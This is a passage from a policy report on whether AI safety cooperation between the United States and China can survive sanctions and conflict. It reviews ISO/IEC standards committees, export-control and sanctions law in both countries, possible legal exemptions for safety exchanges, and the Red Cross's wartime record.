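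The committee circulates the draft, answers comments and revises the text until it has consensus. ISO takes consensus to mean that no important group still opposes a substantial point, so it doesn't require unanimity. The draft then goes to a three-month ballot in which, according to ISO, every full member may vote and members that participate in the committee must. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

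These thresholds make it harder for one state to block a standard when relations break down. If a committee has 31 participating members and all of them vote, at least eight must oppose a draft to stop it, so the United States or China would need seven other members to vote with it. Russia, by contrast, closed the monitoring mission in Ukraine in 2022 with a single refusal.

### The joint committee on AI

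ISO and IEC share a committee on information technology, JTC 1. At a 2017 meeting in Vladivostok, Russia, the committee proposed a subcommittee on AI, SC 42, which first met in Beijing in April 2018. By December 2020, SC 42 had 31 participating members and 16 observers, according to ISO.

Americans hold the central posts. ANSI, the US standards body, runs the secretariat, and the American engineer Wael William Diab is chair until the end of 2027. In the committee's first year Diab, the American nominee, also worked for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. China leads one of the five main working groups, on computational methods. According to the ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) list of officers, the other four have leaders from Canada, the United States, Ireland and Japan.

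Several of the committee's publications bear on safety.

| Publication | First step | Published | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system for AI (ISO/IEC 42001) | Committee approved the plan in October 2020 | December 2023 | 3 years 2 months |
| Functional safety and AI (TR 5469) | Committee approved the project in April 2020 | January 2024 | 3 years 9 months |
| Controllability of automated AI systems (TS 8200) | Committee agreed to hold a ballot in spring 2021 | April 2024 | About 3 years |
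| Impact assessment (ISO/IEC 42005) | Committee agreed to hold a ballot in April 2022 | May 2025 | 3 years 1 month |

The management standard is the best known. To meet it, a company must write an AI policy, assess its risks, assign responsibilities and audit itself. An outside auditor can then certify the company. The functional safety report describes how engineers can use AI inside a safety device, or put ordinary safeguards around a machine that AI controls. The document on controllability is the most relevant to loss of control, because it covers observing what a system is doing and handing control to a person. In April 2023 the committee also agreed to ask members to vote on guidance for human oversight and on firmer requirements for functional safety.

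SC 42's vocabulary, published in 2022, gives a single definition of a controllable AI system: one that lets a person or other outside agent intervene in its functioning. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams could keep their different definitions of "loss of control" because they didn't need to pass a vote. A standards committee has to choose one wording, which is slower but gives officials in both countries a text they can use.

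Two other organisations work on AI standards and have formal ties to SC 42. The ITU, the former telegraph union, is a UN agency whose members are governments, although companies can join its technical work. IEEE, an engineers' association incorporated in New York, admits individuals and companies. It wrote the main Wi-Fi standards, and in 2024 it published a standard on designing autonomous systems to fail safely.

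### Why engineers might keep meeting

Standards work is a poor venue for a leader who wants to protest publicly. Most voters have never heard of SC 42, which normally meets every spring and autumn without needing a summit to set the date. Companies want shared standards because a firm that sells in both China and the United States would rather build one product than two. The Washington think tank ITIF (2020) pointed out that companies also try to get their own patented technology into a standard to earn back their research costs. A company that stays away leaves that opportunity to competitors.

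This is functionalism motivated by profit, and it fits Haas's version of the theory better than Mitrany's. It also means that much of the expertise belongs to companies, whose lawyers may stop engineers from taking part even while their country remains a member.

### The Huawei listing

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, which names organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled goods, software or technical information without a licence. Engineers transfer technical information whenever they discuss a draft standard. IEEE (2019) warned its volunteers that a transfer could take the form of "an email exchange or a conversation" and that a violation could lead to prison.

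IEEE's first guidance, issued on 22 May 2019, barred listed organisations from non-public technical discussions and stopped Huawei's employees from editing or reviewing papers. Researchers around the world objected, and the China Computer Federation suspended cooperation with IEEE's publications division, according to SiliconIndia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*. On 2 June, after American officials had clarified the rules, IEEE's president lifted the restrictions on editing and reviewing (Moura 2019, *A message from the IEEE President*). Huawei's engineers could also join standards groups whose meetings were open. IEEE told people to ask a lawyer about private technical conversations.

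Intel and Qualcomm were among the companies that told employees to stop informal technical talks with Huawei's staff, according to *Top tech firms cut employees' access to Huawei* (Dave and Prentice, 2019). The Commerce Department had not banned contact. Within days of listing Huawei, it had authorised American companies to work with Huawei in standards bodies through August, "as necessary for the development of 5G standards", according to Reuters' *Some big tech firms cut employees' access to* (2019). The companies were more cautious than the law required, probably because 5G was only part of their work and a mistake could be very expensive.

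More than two dozen American standards groups asked the department to exempt standards work, and ANSI's chief executive warned of a "devastating effect" on American competitiveness if companies had to give up leadership roles (Hill, 2019, *Standards bodies ask for clarity on Huawei interactions*). The department eventually acknowledged that US companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, and that those bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to meet (Federal Register, 2024).

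### Five years of repairs

The department needed three rules to undo the damage. The first, in June 2020, let companies release some low-level technology to Huawei without a licence if they did so in a recognised standards organisation. In *New Rule from Commerce Department Enables U.S. Companies to More Fully Engage* (2020), ANSI welcomed it as a remedy for the uncertainty. But the rule did not cover other listed companies that attended the same meetings as Huawei.

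The second rule, in September 2022, extended the exemption to most listed organisations and to some software. It still did not cover more than 400 organisations that the department had listed since June 2020 under other provisions. One organisation told the department that its lawyers would probably keep it out of any meeting a listed company might attend. Another respondent feared that companies shut out of standards work would keep quiet about security flaws they found.

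In July 2024 the department removed qualifying standards work from the export rules, even when listed companies are present. The exemption now also covers work on published standards, such as testing whether a product complies. The department judged that losing American leadership in standards was a far greater threat to national security than letting listed companies see some low-level technology.

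The 2024 rule covers only less sensitive technology and certain encryption, and the participants must be working on a standard that they have published or intend to publish. An agreed format for reporting AI accidents would probably qualify, but a technique for bringing out a model's hacking ability would not if the two sides meant to keep it secret.

### Russia after February 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the same bodies had to operate under much wider sanctions. On 8 March 2022, ISO announced that it had postponed all Russian-led technical meetings, with the agreement of its Russian member (Mujica 2022, *Message from the ISO Secretary-General*). The Russian committee of the IEC also agreed to suspend the work it led, and neither organisation expelled Russia.

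Two weeks later Mujica (2022) told members that ISO would remain "an open and neutral platform". ANSI had advised Americans that they could work alongside Russians if the process was open and the information was neither proprietary nor controlled. European Commission officials had said informally that Europeans could attend too.

The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, took stricter measures after a unanimous vote by their presidential committee in early March, according to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC Cooperation with DSTU, BELST, Rosstandart, EASC* (2022). They suspended their agreements with Russia and Belarus, removed both countries' experts from their document systems and told committees to exclude anyone from the two countries' national standards bodies who was taking part informally. They also suspended work with a Eurasian standards council that includes Russia, but kept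 separate agreements with other council members, including Kazakhstan and Armenia.

ISO and the European standards bodies treated Russia differently partly because of its status in each. Russia was a full member of ISO but only an outside partner of the European bodies, which could drop it, as CERN later did. Germany's standards institute, DIN, followed both policies. It stopped selling standards to Russia but told German experts that they could still attend ISO meetings with Russians present (DIN, 2022).

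Standards Australia, an ISO member, wanted ISO and IEC to take a stronger position against Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to Pump Industry's *Standards Australia condemns Russian invasion of Ukraine*. The IAQG, an aerospace industry group, suspended its Russian member companies and stopped recognising quality certificates held by Russian firms. The ITU kept Russia as a member, but in September 2022 its member governments elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, as secretary-general over a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25. Russia lost its seat on the union's council in a vote the following week.

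Anton Shalaev, who led Russia's delegation to ISO's general assembly that month, claimed that Russia still had full access to standards and kept its rights to chair committees and run secretariats (Russian Standardization Institute (2022)). He had an interest in making Russia look less isolated, but ISO's later records partly support him, because they show that Russia could still compete to run a subcommittee. In March 2026 ISO's technical board thanked Russia, Iran and Sweden for offering to run one on automated mining, then chose Sweden, according to JSA's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026).

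In a smaller decision in spring 2026, ISO/TC 154, a committee on business documents, appointed two people to represent it at SC 42, from candidates put forward by the South Korean and Russian standards bodies. *Appointment of the liaison representatives from TC 154* (2026) records seven approvals, 12 abstentions and no objections. Members often abstain because they have no interest in a subject, so the 12 may not have been protesting. Even if some were, the voting rules let them withhold support from a Russian nominee without stopping the work.

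### Rivalry, speed and subject

Governments compete in these committees as well as cooperate. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* found that China had become the most active participant across ISO and IEC and held five to 17 times as many leadership positions in their technical committees as before. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 set a goal of countering Chinese influence in international bodies, including the ITU, where Chinese companies had proposed standards for facial recognition. But the United States remains active too. Between January and early March 2026, ISO's technical board appointed or reappointed six committee chairs nominated by China and five nominated by the United States, including one who will lead JTC 1 from 2027.

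Rivalry can distort a standard, but it also gives both countries a reason to attend standards meetings. The Commerce Department restored American participation because it feared that others would write the rules without the United States, not out of goodwill towards Huawei. This motive should survive bad relations better than goodwill would. It would weaken if one country came to believe that it could get its standards adopted without the other. Russia has begun building an alternative forum, and in September 2024 it hosted the first in-person meeting of the heads of the BRICS countries' standards bodies in Moscow, according to the Russian Standardization Institute (2024).

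Slowness is a more serious weakness for AI safety. SC 42 approved its plan for the management standard in October 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and the standard came out more than three years later, when ChatGPT had been in use for a year. If a committee took three years to agree on a test of hacking ability, the test would be designed for models that nobody uses any more. Delay matters less for vocabulary, reporting forms and record-keeping rules, which can stay useful as models change.

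SC 42 has probably stayed open to rivals partly because it has avoided the most sensitive questions. A company can meet its management standard by assessing its risks and documenting its decisions, but the standard sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. Nobody could have learned from a certificate whether OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face. The committee has a formal link with MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops tests for AI, so it could move closer to measuring dangerous abilities, but that would make its work harder to share with a rival, according to Bucknall and colleagues' ratings.

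### From frozen talks to world war

Standards work has continued when government talks stopped. SC 42 met in October 2022 and April 2023, while China was refusing military talks with the United States, and again in October 2024, after the official AI talks had lapsed. A Chinese engineer still led the working group on computational methods.

Standards bodies have also stayed open to rivals under sanctions, but less completely. After the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, the committees continued, but engineers stopped talking freely in them. Russia kept its place in ISO but lost its links with European standards bodies. The Huawei case shows that an AI safety body's exemption should be in force before sanctions are. Even a short gap gives company lawyers time to tell staff to stay away, and the Commerce Department spent five years persuading companies that it was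 safe to return.

ISO membership has also survived limited war. Russia and Ukraine both remained members while fighting each other. In March 2026, around the time of the US war with Iran, ISO's technical board accepted Iran's nominee to chair a committee on detergents and similar chemicals. But membership requires little cooperation between enemies, because two national offices can vote on the same draft without communicating. These cases are much weaker evidence that the two countries' engineers would write a draft together.

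Standards bodies have a poor record of staying open to rivals during great-power wars. CircleID's *Trump's Assault on 5G Standards Bodies* (2019) states that all international standards activity ceased during the two world wars. That is slightly too strong, since the telegraph union kept up some technical work during the first. But ISO's predecessor, the International Federation of the National Standardizing Associations, closed down in 1942 even though its secretariat was in neutral Switzerland. Two years later the Allies set up a replacement without Germany or Japan. It merged with what was left of the old federation to form ISO, which began work in 1947, and Germany did not join until 1951. A war between the United States and China could well split SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI standards, in the same way, although engineers on both sides could go on using every standard it had already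 published.

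## Can the law protect contact between scientists of hostile states?

Hostile states can keep using a published standard because no government can easily take back a text already in circulation. Scientists who want to write something new together face more legal risk. An American and a Chinese researcher who design a safety test together could face prison if they misjudge either country's rules on sanctions, technology or secrets. Both countries' laws contain written exceptions for named activities, but most of these protect finished publications better than the work that leads to them.

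### What American law forbids

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets a president who has declared a national emergency freeze foreigners' property and forbid Americans to provide them with services. China's leading universities, such as Tsinghua, are not on the Treasury's main blocking list, so in practice export controls cause more trouble than sanctions do. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which helped organise the 2024 meeting on red lines, has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since March 2025.

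Export controls also apply inside the United States. If a researcher in Boston shows controlled technology to a Chinese doctoral student in the same laboratory, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents are exempt.

The government can extend these controls very quickly. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic shut the models off for all customers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026) notes that the order treated remote use of a model as a controlled release, although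 three official opinions since 2009 had said that remote use of software was not an export. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). For those 18 days, a Chinese scientist would have needed a licence to help an American colleague test either model.

US research-security rules set conditions on federal funding. Scientists who apply for federal grants must disclose their foreign posts and funding, and a 2022 law bars members of certain foreign talent programmes from federal research awards. These rules don't forbid joint papers, but a researcher accused of filling in a form wrongly can lose a grant or be charged with fraud, as Gang Chen was.

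The harshest law is the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which the US government now uses only against Cuba. In a declared war, it forbids Americans to trade with anyone living in the enemy country. It also forbids them to send people there any letter, document or message without permission.

### The Berman Amendment

In 1988 Congress limited the president's power to block trade under both IEEPA and the Trading with the Enemy Act by exempting publications, films, photographs "or other informational materials". The appeals court in *Kalantari v. Nitv* described the change, named after Representative Howard Berman, as a reaction to several government seizures of magazines and books from countries under embargo.

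The Treasury took this to cover only physical objects. When the broadcaster ABC wanted to televise the 1991 Pan American Games from Havana, the department refused to let it pay for the rights, and in *Capital Cities/ABC, Inc. v. Brady* (1990) a federal court upheld the refusal. Congress responded in 1994 by extending the exemption to any information "regardless of format or medium of transmission", so an emailed paper has the same protection as a printed one. *Legislative History Berman Amendment* documents the change.

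The exemption itself excludes information that export-control law restricts on certain security grounds and anything that the espionage laws forbid people to disclose. The Treasury also interpreted it to cover only works that already existed in full, so an American could import a finished Iranian article but could not help to write or improve it.

That third limit caused a dispute in 2003. The Treasury told IEEE, the engineers' association, that it could publish papers by Iranian authors but needed a licence to correct their grammar or reorder their sentences. In *James Lewis on current legal restrictions on publishers*, Lewis (2004) replied that the Berman Amendment already denied the government this authority. In April 2004 the Treasury accepted that IEEE's peer review and copy-editing needed no licence. Book publishers still could not commission or rewrite manuscripts, and several of them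 sued that autumn. The Iranian Nobel laureate Shirin Ebadi, who wanted to publish a memoir in the United States, also sued.

The department relented in December 2004 and issued a general licence, a standing permission that nobody has to apply for. It let Americans collaborate on written works with authors in Iran, Cuba and Sudan, edit those works heavily and pay advances. It excluded those countries' governments but not their universities. This is the closest American precedent for protecting collaboration rather than finished work, though it covered only publishing and only the named countries.

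Courts have also enforced the Berman Amendment against a president in a dispute with China. In 2020 Trump tried to use IEEPA to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok in the United States, and two federal judges blocked him, partly because the app carries informational materials. But in 2024 Congress passed a separate law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned.

The amendment's protection in a great-power war depends on whether Congress declares war. The amendment limits the president's powers under one section of the Trading with the Enemy Act, but the ban on sending messages to the enemy is in a different section, which takes effect when Congress declares war. Congress has not done so since 1942. If the United States fought China without a declaration, as it did in Korea, a president relying on IEEPA would have no power to stop an American from emailing a published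 paper to Beijing.

### Published and fundamental research

Export controls have separate exceptions, which grew out of a Cold War dispute. In August 1982, the Defense Department forced about 100 papers to be withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego that Soviet scientists could attend. The next month, a National Academy of Sciences panel reported that open research was a minor source of leaks to the Soviet Union compared with espionage and trade.

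President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 of September 1985 largely adopted the panel's view. The directive covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. It requires the government to classify any federally funded research of this kind that it wants to keep secret. Officials may restrict the unclassified work only as statutes provide. The directive is still in force, but a later president could revoke it unilaterally.

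The Commerce Department's rules turn this policy into two exclusions. The first covers published information, as well as any draft or dataset that a scientist sends to a foreign co-author, editor or conference organiser with the intention of publishing it. The second covers the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no secrecy for commercial or security reasons. The Entity List restricts only items that fall under the rules, so an American can send such a draft even to a listed institute.

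Neither exclusion covers controlled technology supplied as an input to the research. A company that lends its unreleased model to a university for a joint test has not published the model, even if the university publishes the results.

### NeurIPS and its lawyers

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, misread US sanctions in 2026. In the handbook for that year's meeting, issued on 23 March, it said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to anyone representing a sanctioned organisation (Caixin Global's *Top AI conference tightens sanctions compliance, snaring Chinese tech giants* (2026)). The handbook linked to a search tool that covered many US lists, including one that names Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC but only restricts trading in the companies' securities.

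The China Association for Science and Technology, China's main federation of scientists, announced a boycott that Friday, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. The organisers reversed the policy within four days. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers, and said its corrected policy matched those of IEEE and ACM, the computer scientists' association. The conference still turns away submissions from institutions on the Treasury's blocking list, but Huawei's researchers can submit.

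The boycott continued after the mistake was corrected. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported that the Chinese association still refuses to count NeurIPS 2026 papers when it assesses scientists' work. A Chinese researcher can therefore publish a safety paper there legally and still get less credit for it at home.

NeurIPS's first policy was also probably stricter than the law. The Treasury had told IEEE in 2004 that peer review of Iranian papers needed no licence under the same statute. A conference has little reason to test that in court, because a wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison, while turning away a paper does the organisers almost no harm.

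### China's rules

Chinese law is less clear for researchers. The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, covers documents and data relating to "national security and interests" as well as state secrets, but doesn't define those interests. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires an official assessment before anyone sends "important data" abroad. Since March 2024, data from academic cooperation has needed no assessment if it contains no personal information or important data. Government-funded authors must deposit their data with their own institution before giving it to a foreign journal that asks for it.

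On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would ban the export of AI-driven methods for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict the export of AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

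The draft has several exceptions that matter for science.

- Technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers would be outside the controls.
- Companies that release a restricted technology as open source would receive an automatic licence, so they could file the paperwork and proceed almost at once. The same would apply to joint research that uses overseas resources and to work on international standards.
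- Foreigners could keep using restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, because no technology would leave China. The American order of June 2026 had taken the opposite view of remote access.
- Members of WAICO, the Shanghai-based organisation that the United States has not joined, would get extra help with exports for its joint projects.

*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, was open for public comment until 15 November, but its registration requirement applied from the first day. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or transfer control of it to a foreign owner, and must name the recipient, the country and the intended use. The AI developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed this registration by 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its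 AI from going global* (2026), so the procedure is at least workable for large companies.

The Chinese exclusion for published work covers only technology that is already public, while the American one also covers manuscripts that their authors intend to publish. Under the Chinese draft rule, two co-authors working on a restricted subject would therefore need an automatic licence while they were cooperating.

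### One project under both systems

Suppose a scientist in Boston and another at Tsinghua devise a test for whether an AI model is hiding dangerous abilities, and begin by writing a paper about it. US law lets them exchange drafts freely because neither is under sanctions and they intend to publish. The Boston scientist must disclose the collaboration if a federal grant pays for it. In China, Tsinghua would check the draft for secrets. The test does not obviously fall under the technologies named so far, so the work could probably go ahead without a licence.

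The scientists then want to share the test questions themselves, which they can't publish. If the questions were public, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and a good score would be meaningless. But keeping the questions secret removes the test's best legal protection, because both American research exclusions depend on an intention to publish.

Sending ordinary questions to Tsinghua would probably require no American licence, but sending them to the listed academy might. Questions that included working attack software or methods for growing a dangerous pathogen could require a licence for any recipient in China. The Boston scientist could also break the law by showing such questions to a Chinese student in the same building. The Berman Amendment would be little help because the export rules have rested on a separate statute since 2018.

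| Law | Joint paper | Unpublished test set |
|---|---|---|
| US sanctions | Lawful unless a participant is on the blocking list | The same |
| US export controls | Do not apply, even to a draft | May require a licence, depending on contents and recipient |
| Chinese technology controls (draft) | Do not apply after publication; before that, the subject matters | Licence for restricted subjects, perhaps automatic for joint research; no export of prohibited ones |
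| Chinese data and secrecy law | Institution checks for secrets | The same, with an official assessment if the set contains important data |

The scientists could avoid most of this by each writing a separate set of questions using an agreed published method, running it at home, and exchanging only the scores. They could not check each other's questions for mistakes, but neither would have to export anything sensitive.

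### Three ways to write an exception

The US-China science agreement, first signed in 1979, officially encourages contact between the two countries' scientists. The two governments renewed it for five years on 13 December 2024 after long negotiations. The new text covers only basic research and excludes work to develop critical and emerging technologies (McKenzie (2024), in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*). The US government's 2024 list of those technologies includes techniques for improving AI safety, so the agreement may well exclude the work this pair of scientists wants to do.

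The renewed agreement also covers only work between the two governments, whereas earlier versions extended to universities and students. Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy quote its more useful additions in *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* (CSIS). Each side must use its "best efforts" to let the other's people and equipment in and out promptly, and neither should arbitrarily detain participants or stop them leaving. But as China IPR pointed out in *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), all cooperation remains subject to each country's laws, so the agreement does not override export controls or sanctions. China IPR called the agreement a "narrow and weak bridge", though better than no framework.

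Congress took the opposite approach with the Wolf Amendment, a budget clause that restricts NASA's projects with China and Chinese-owned companies. NASA can proceed with a particular project if it consults the FBI and then certifies to Congress, 30 days ahead, that no sensitive technology will pass to China and that no official involved is known to have taken part in human rights abuses.

The exception has allowed cooperation on safety. In early 2021 NASA obtained Congress's agreement to exchange data with China's space agency so that their spacecraft around Mars would not collide. Like an AI warning, the exchange benefited both sides and involved narrow data, but orbits change predictably and the agencies had time to wait for approval. Governments dealing with a runaway AI agent would not have 30 days. Officials have also applied the ban more broadly than its wording requires. In 2013 managers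 at a NASA centre in California turned away Chinese astronomers from a conference on distant planets. Wolf wrote that his clause did not cover individuals attending such a meeting, and NASA reversed the decision.

In December 2022, UN Security Council Resolution 2664 created a standing exception to all UN asset freezes for the money, goods and services needed for humanitarian aid. Before then, aid groups often had to check separate rules for each UN sanctions regime to find out whether they could pay a port fee to an official whose assets were frozen. UN agencies, the Red Cross and many other aid organisations can now use the exception without asking permission first. The United States and China both voted for the resolution, and only India abstained. Within two weeks, the US Treasury added matching licences to its own sanctions.

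| Model | Starting point | Who has to act before work begins | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science agreement | Encourages cooperation | Agencies of both governments | Overrides no other law |
| Wolf Amendment | Forbids cooperation | NASA, case by case | Too slow for an emergency |
| Resolution 2664 | Permits a named activity | Nobody | Covers asset freezes but not export controls |

Resolution 2664 is the best model of the three for incident warnings, because an engineer could send a warning first and report it afterwards. Joint testing is risky enough to justify something closer to the Wolf procedure, but with a much shorter deadline.

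### What an AI safety carve-out would have to say

A small piece of such a law already exists. In 2017 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate export controls, exempted two activities from its controls on hacking technology: reporting a software flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, and exchanging the information needed to deal with a cyberattack. The group includes the United States and Russia but not China. US rules have included the exemption since 2022. An AI safety exemption could extend it from cyberattacks to AI incidents generally, and would need terms like these in both countries.

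- It should define the activity and not the institution, so that a scientist at a listed institute can still send or receive a warning.
- It should cover unpublished material that both sides agree to keep confidential, which is the gap the test questions fell into.
- Permission should extend to the ordinary work around the exchange, such as translation, editing and paying for a secure server, and to foreign colleagues already in the country.
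- It should exclude the weights of unreleased models, and methods of bringing out dangerous abilities, except for details that someone needs to contain an incident under way.
- It should name each law it overrides. In the United States these would include the export-control statute, IEEPA and the section of the Trading with the Enemy Act that bans messages. In China they would include the secrecy, data and counter-espionage laws.
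- Neither government should be able to withdraw it without several months' notice.

A government can repeal any of these protections, but some are harder to repeal than others. The US Treasury can cancel a general licence in a day. Only Congress can repeal a statutory exception, by passing a new law, and until it does, a judge can enforce the exception against the president, as happened with TikTok in 2020. Chinese courts are very unlikely to stop a security ministry in the same way, so China's protections would depend mostly on its government's wish to keep receiving American warnings. A notice period before repeal would at least stop either side from criminalising contact that was lawful when it took place.

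Scientists may still be too frightened to use an exception. Seligsohn and Kennedy note that joint US-Chinese publications have fallen since 2018, when the Justice Department began its China Initiative, the campaign in which prosecutors charged Gang Chen. The pandemic and worsening relations also contributed to the decline. But when Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), they found widespread fear that led many to consider leaving the country or no longer applying for federal grants.

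Clearer drafting would only partly help with this. The exception could include worked examples, and an agency could promise to answer scientists' questions within a few days, in writing they could rely on in court. The law could also require prosecutors to get a senior official's approval before charging anyone over work that appeared to fall within the exception. In China, a scientist would want the exception in writing from the security ministry, because a promise from the science ministry would offer little reassurance if they were interrogated.

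The hardest objection to answer is that safety work can make a rival's AI more capable. RAND would keep technical methods out of the talks for this reason, and no legal definition can separate safety from capability cleanly. An exemption limited to warnings, reporting forms and checks on declared facts seems the right place to start, because it would reveal little, although the shared test set would remain subject to ordinary licensing. The two governments could then add joint tests to the exemption one at a time, after specialists on each side had examined what the other could learn from each test. Tests that revealed too much would still need a licence.

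## Can a neutral body work across front lines? The Red Cross record

Even if both countries' laws let officials exchange AI warnings during a war, an intermediary might have to carry the messages between them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a private humanitarian organisation in Geneva, has long done comparable work. Its delegates visit prisoners, deliver family news and help with prisoner exchanges. Some governments at war have let them into hundreds of camps, while others have shut them out completely.

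### Why enemies let it in

The Third Geneva Convention of 1949 gives ICRC delegates the right to visit prisoners of war wherever they are held and to interview them without a guard listening. A government may stop the visits only temporarily, for pressing military reasons. Because every state has ratified the convention, the ICRC never has to argue in the middle of a war about whether visits are legitimate. Its position is weaker in civil wars, where the treaties only let it offer its services.

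No government has a vote in the ICRC. It is an association under Swiss law, governed by an assembly whose members are all Swiss and choose their own successors. No group of states can order it to drop one side of a war, whereas CERN's member states could vote to end cooperation with Russia. The ICRC is also large, and reported 17,337 staff and operations in more than 90 countries for 2025 (ICRC, 2026).

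The ICRC does not say which side is in the right, and it keeps most of what it sees confidential. After visiting a prison, its delegates take their findings to the authorities that run it. The ICRC explains that it marks every report as confidential and tries to sign an agreement beforehand in which the authorities promise not to pass its findings on, and not to let a court use them without its consent. In a memorandum, the ICRC argues that it needs confidentiality to build trust, get access and keep its staff safe.

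International judges have accepted that argument. In 1999 prosecutors at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wanted to call a former ICRC interpreter as a witness. The tribunal refused to hear him because it found that customary international law lets the ICRC withhold what its staff learn at work. The decision, which the ICRC reproduces in its casebook, would not have covered things he learned in private life. The privilege can also disadvantage prisoners. At Guantanamo Bay, defence lawyers asked a US military commission to order the government to hand over ICRC reports, and the ICRC opposed them, claiming an absolute right to non-disclosure.

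All of this makes it safer for a government to admit the ICRC, but the main reason to do so is reciprocity. A government that lets delegates visit the enemy prisoners it holds can hope for news of its own captured soldiers and better treatment for them.

### Prisoners in the two world wars

The ICRC opened its International Prisoners-of-War Agency in Geneva on 21 August 1914, less than three weeks after Germany declared war on France. At its peak, the agency had about 1,200 workers, most of them volunteers. By 1923 they had filled in some 7 million index cards and traced about 2 million prisoners. The agency also passed on roughly 20 million letters and messages and 1.9 million parcels. Although no treaty required the belligerents to use a central agency, they used it because all the main armies soon held large numbers of enemy soldiers and wanted news of their own captured men.

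A 1929 Geneva convention on prisoners gave the ICRC a firmer legal basis for its work in the Second World War. Its delegates made more than 11,000 camp visits, and it delivered tens of millions of parcels, many of them containing food for British, American and French prisoners in Germany.

Prisoner exchanges depended on how many men each side held. In October 1941 Britain and Germany were about to swap badly wounded prisoners across the Channel when Germany called off the exchange, because it would have returned far more men than it received. In May 1943 the Allies captured about 100,000 Germans in Tunisia, and Germany then had much more to gain from an exchange. That October, thousands of sick and wounded prisoners went home through the neutral Swedish port of Gothenburg, in an exchange that Swiss and Swedish diplomats and the ICRC had helped arrange.

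The ICRC had almost no access on the German-Soviet front. The Soviet Union had not joined the 1929 convention, but in July 1941 it offered to observe the older Hague rules if Germany did the same. Germany did not accept. Of the about 5.7 million Soviet soldiers Germany captured, about 3.3 million died in captivity, compared with fewer than one in 20 of its British and American prisoners. Germany's leaders chose to let Soviet prisoners starve, so the lack of visits cannot explain most of that difference. They were also willing to leave their own captured soldiers without protection, so the ICRC had no bargain to offer them.

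Japan, which had signed the 1929 convention but never ratified it, treated even a list of prisoners as a military secret. The Japanese navy executed the ICRC's delegate in Borneo, Matthäus Vischer, and his wife in December 1943. The accusations against them included trying to find out how many prisoners and internees Japan held there.

### The price of silence

In autumn 1942 the ICRC's members considered a public appeal about the treatment of civilians, including deportations. They already had reports that Germany was murdering Jews on a huge scale. Their draft named neither Germany nor the Jews, and most members at first supported it. On 14 October, after the Swiss president, Philipp Etter, and others had argued against the appeal, the committee decided not to issue it. Opponents thought it would achieve nothing and could endanger the ICRC's work for prisoners of war. The Swiss government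 also wanted to avoid provoking Germany. The ICRC has since described its response to the Holocaust as the greatest failure in its history.

The fear of losing access was reasonable but probably exaggerated. Germany admitted delegates to camps for British and American soldiers mainly because Britain and the United States held German prisoners, and an appeal from Geneva would not have changed that. It is less clear that an appeal would have saved anyone.

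Even the visits Germany allowed could produce misleading reports. An ICRC delegate, Maurice Rossel, wrote a favourable report on the Theresienstadt ghetto after German officials led him through it in June 1944. They had deported thousands of its inmates to Auschwitz and then cleaned and decorated the ghetto before he arrived.

Later critics objected to the rule of silence itself. French doctors who had worked for the Red Cross in Nigeria's civil war helped to found Médecins Sans Frontières in 1971, partly because they wanted to speak publicly about what they saw. In October 2003 ICRC delegates found American guards abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq and complained privately to the US military. The public learned of the abuse only in April 2004, when American journalists published photographs.

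The ICRC's defenders reply that its delegates could complain about Abu Ghraib only because the United States had let them in, and that a body known for publishing what it saw would be allowed to see much less. The ICRC does sometimes speak out publicly when abuses are serious and repeated and private complaints have failed. In 1983 it publicly accused Iran and Iraq of grave violations. In October 2022 it said it had been unable to reach thousands of prisoners from the war in Ukraine. *The Kyiv Independent* quoted its explanation that it could not enter a prison "by force".

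Silence is easier to justify when it protects existing access than when a government has refused access for years, although even then the ICRC may have other work in that country to lose.

### Russia and Ukraine

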